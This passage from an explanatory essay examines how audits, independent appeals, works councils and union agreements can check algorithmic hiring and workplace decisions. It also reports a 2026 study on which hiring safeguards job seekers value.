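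At the imagined bank, a recruiter would check the system, a colleague would check a sample of her decisions, and an auditor who changed every few years would check them both. Rotating auditors would make it harder for a vendor to keep choosing one that never fails anyone. But each new auditor would have to learn the system from scratch, and Laux acknowledges that rotation can reduce expertise. Groups can also amplify their members' errors if one person's opinion sways the rest.

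Laux intended his principles mainly for public institutions and did not test them together. They are weaker in a company because senior management may appoint everyone in the oversight chain. If two reviewers and an internal auditor all report to the executive who bought the software, they provide less protection than one outsider whom that executive cannot dismiss.

### What workers can add

To keep an appeal from just repeating the first review, the employer should assign a reviewer who did not take part in the decision, show the reviewer the worker's evidence before the system's output, and let the reviewer reverse the result. A decision is easier to correct before it takes effect, so a warehouse could keep paying a worker until it has heard the appeal. This would cost the employer wages, including during some appeals that have no merit.

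A works council, which employees elect to represent them within a company, can compare many workers' results and find patterns that individual appeals would miss. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. German law also presumes that a council assessing AI needs an outside expert, whom the employer normally has to pay. Spain requires companies to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs.

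The power to withhold agreement gives German works councils more influence than consultation alone would. A council can make its consent depend on a joint test, a minimum time for each review or protection for managers who override the system. It can also ask for results by age and disability, which New York's audits leave out. In Bovens's terms, the council becomes a forum that can impose consequences before anyone is harmed.

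Unions can bargain for the same terms, and a contract can tailor them to one workplace more precisely than a law such as SB 947 can. A warehouse agreement might require a supervisor to confirm that a scanner was working before its data counted against anyone. But bargaining takes time, and many workplaces have neither a union nor a works council. Job applicants have the least influence because representatives answer to current employees. These arrangements give workers power over a system, but that alone does not show that its decisions become more accurate.

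### Seeming fair and being accurate

How an employer makes a decision may affect how readily people accept it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

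| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, compared with AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, compared with AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |

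Job seekers valued having a human make the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They valued an audit much less, perhaps because an audit gives a rejected applicant nothing she can use.

How much participants valued an appeal, an audit or a human evaluation from the start barely changed when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants rather than 10%. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may value these procedures partly as signs of respect. But participants may also have doubted that an appeal to an error-prone employer would work, and the study could not separate these explanations.

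The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to wait weeks for an appeal or learn that it had failed. The study also measured which system people preferred, not how fair they thought it was. Other experiments asked about fairness directly. In research that Wang and colleagues cite, applicants judged fully automated hiring less fair than hiring that involved a person, but adding a human supervisor to an automated lending decision did not affect how fair people thought it was. People may care more about who makes a decision than about who supervises it.

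A procedure can seem fairer without changing any outcome. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged a decision fairer if they could speak first, even when it was too late to influence the result. The warehouse's human resources officer, who meets workers but cannot change the decision, could earn their trust without correcting any errors. Conversely, a careful joint test could prevent many wrongful rejections without the people affected knowing.

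In the same study, 7.8% of participants doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it, so employers also cannot take a steady supply of applicants as proof of trust.

Of the two arrangements at the top of the table, only the first lets a person see the applicants whom the AI would reject. Job seekers preferred it by just three percentage points, so this difference may not be obvious from appearances.
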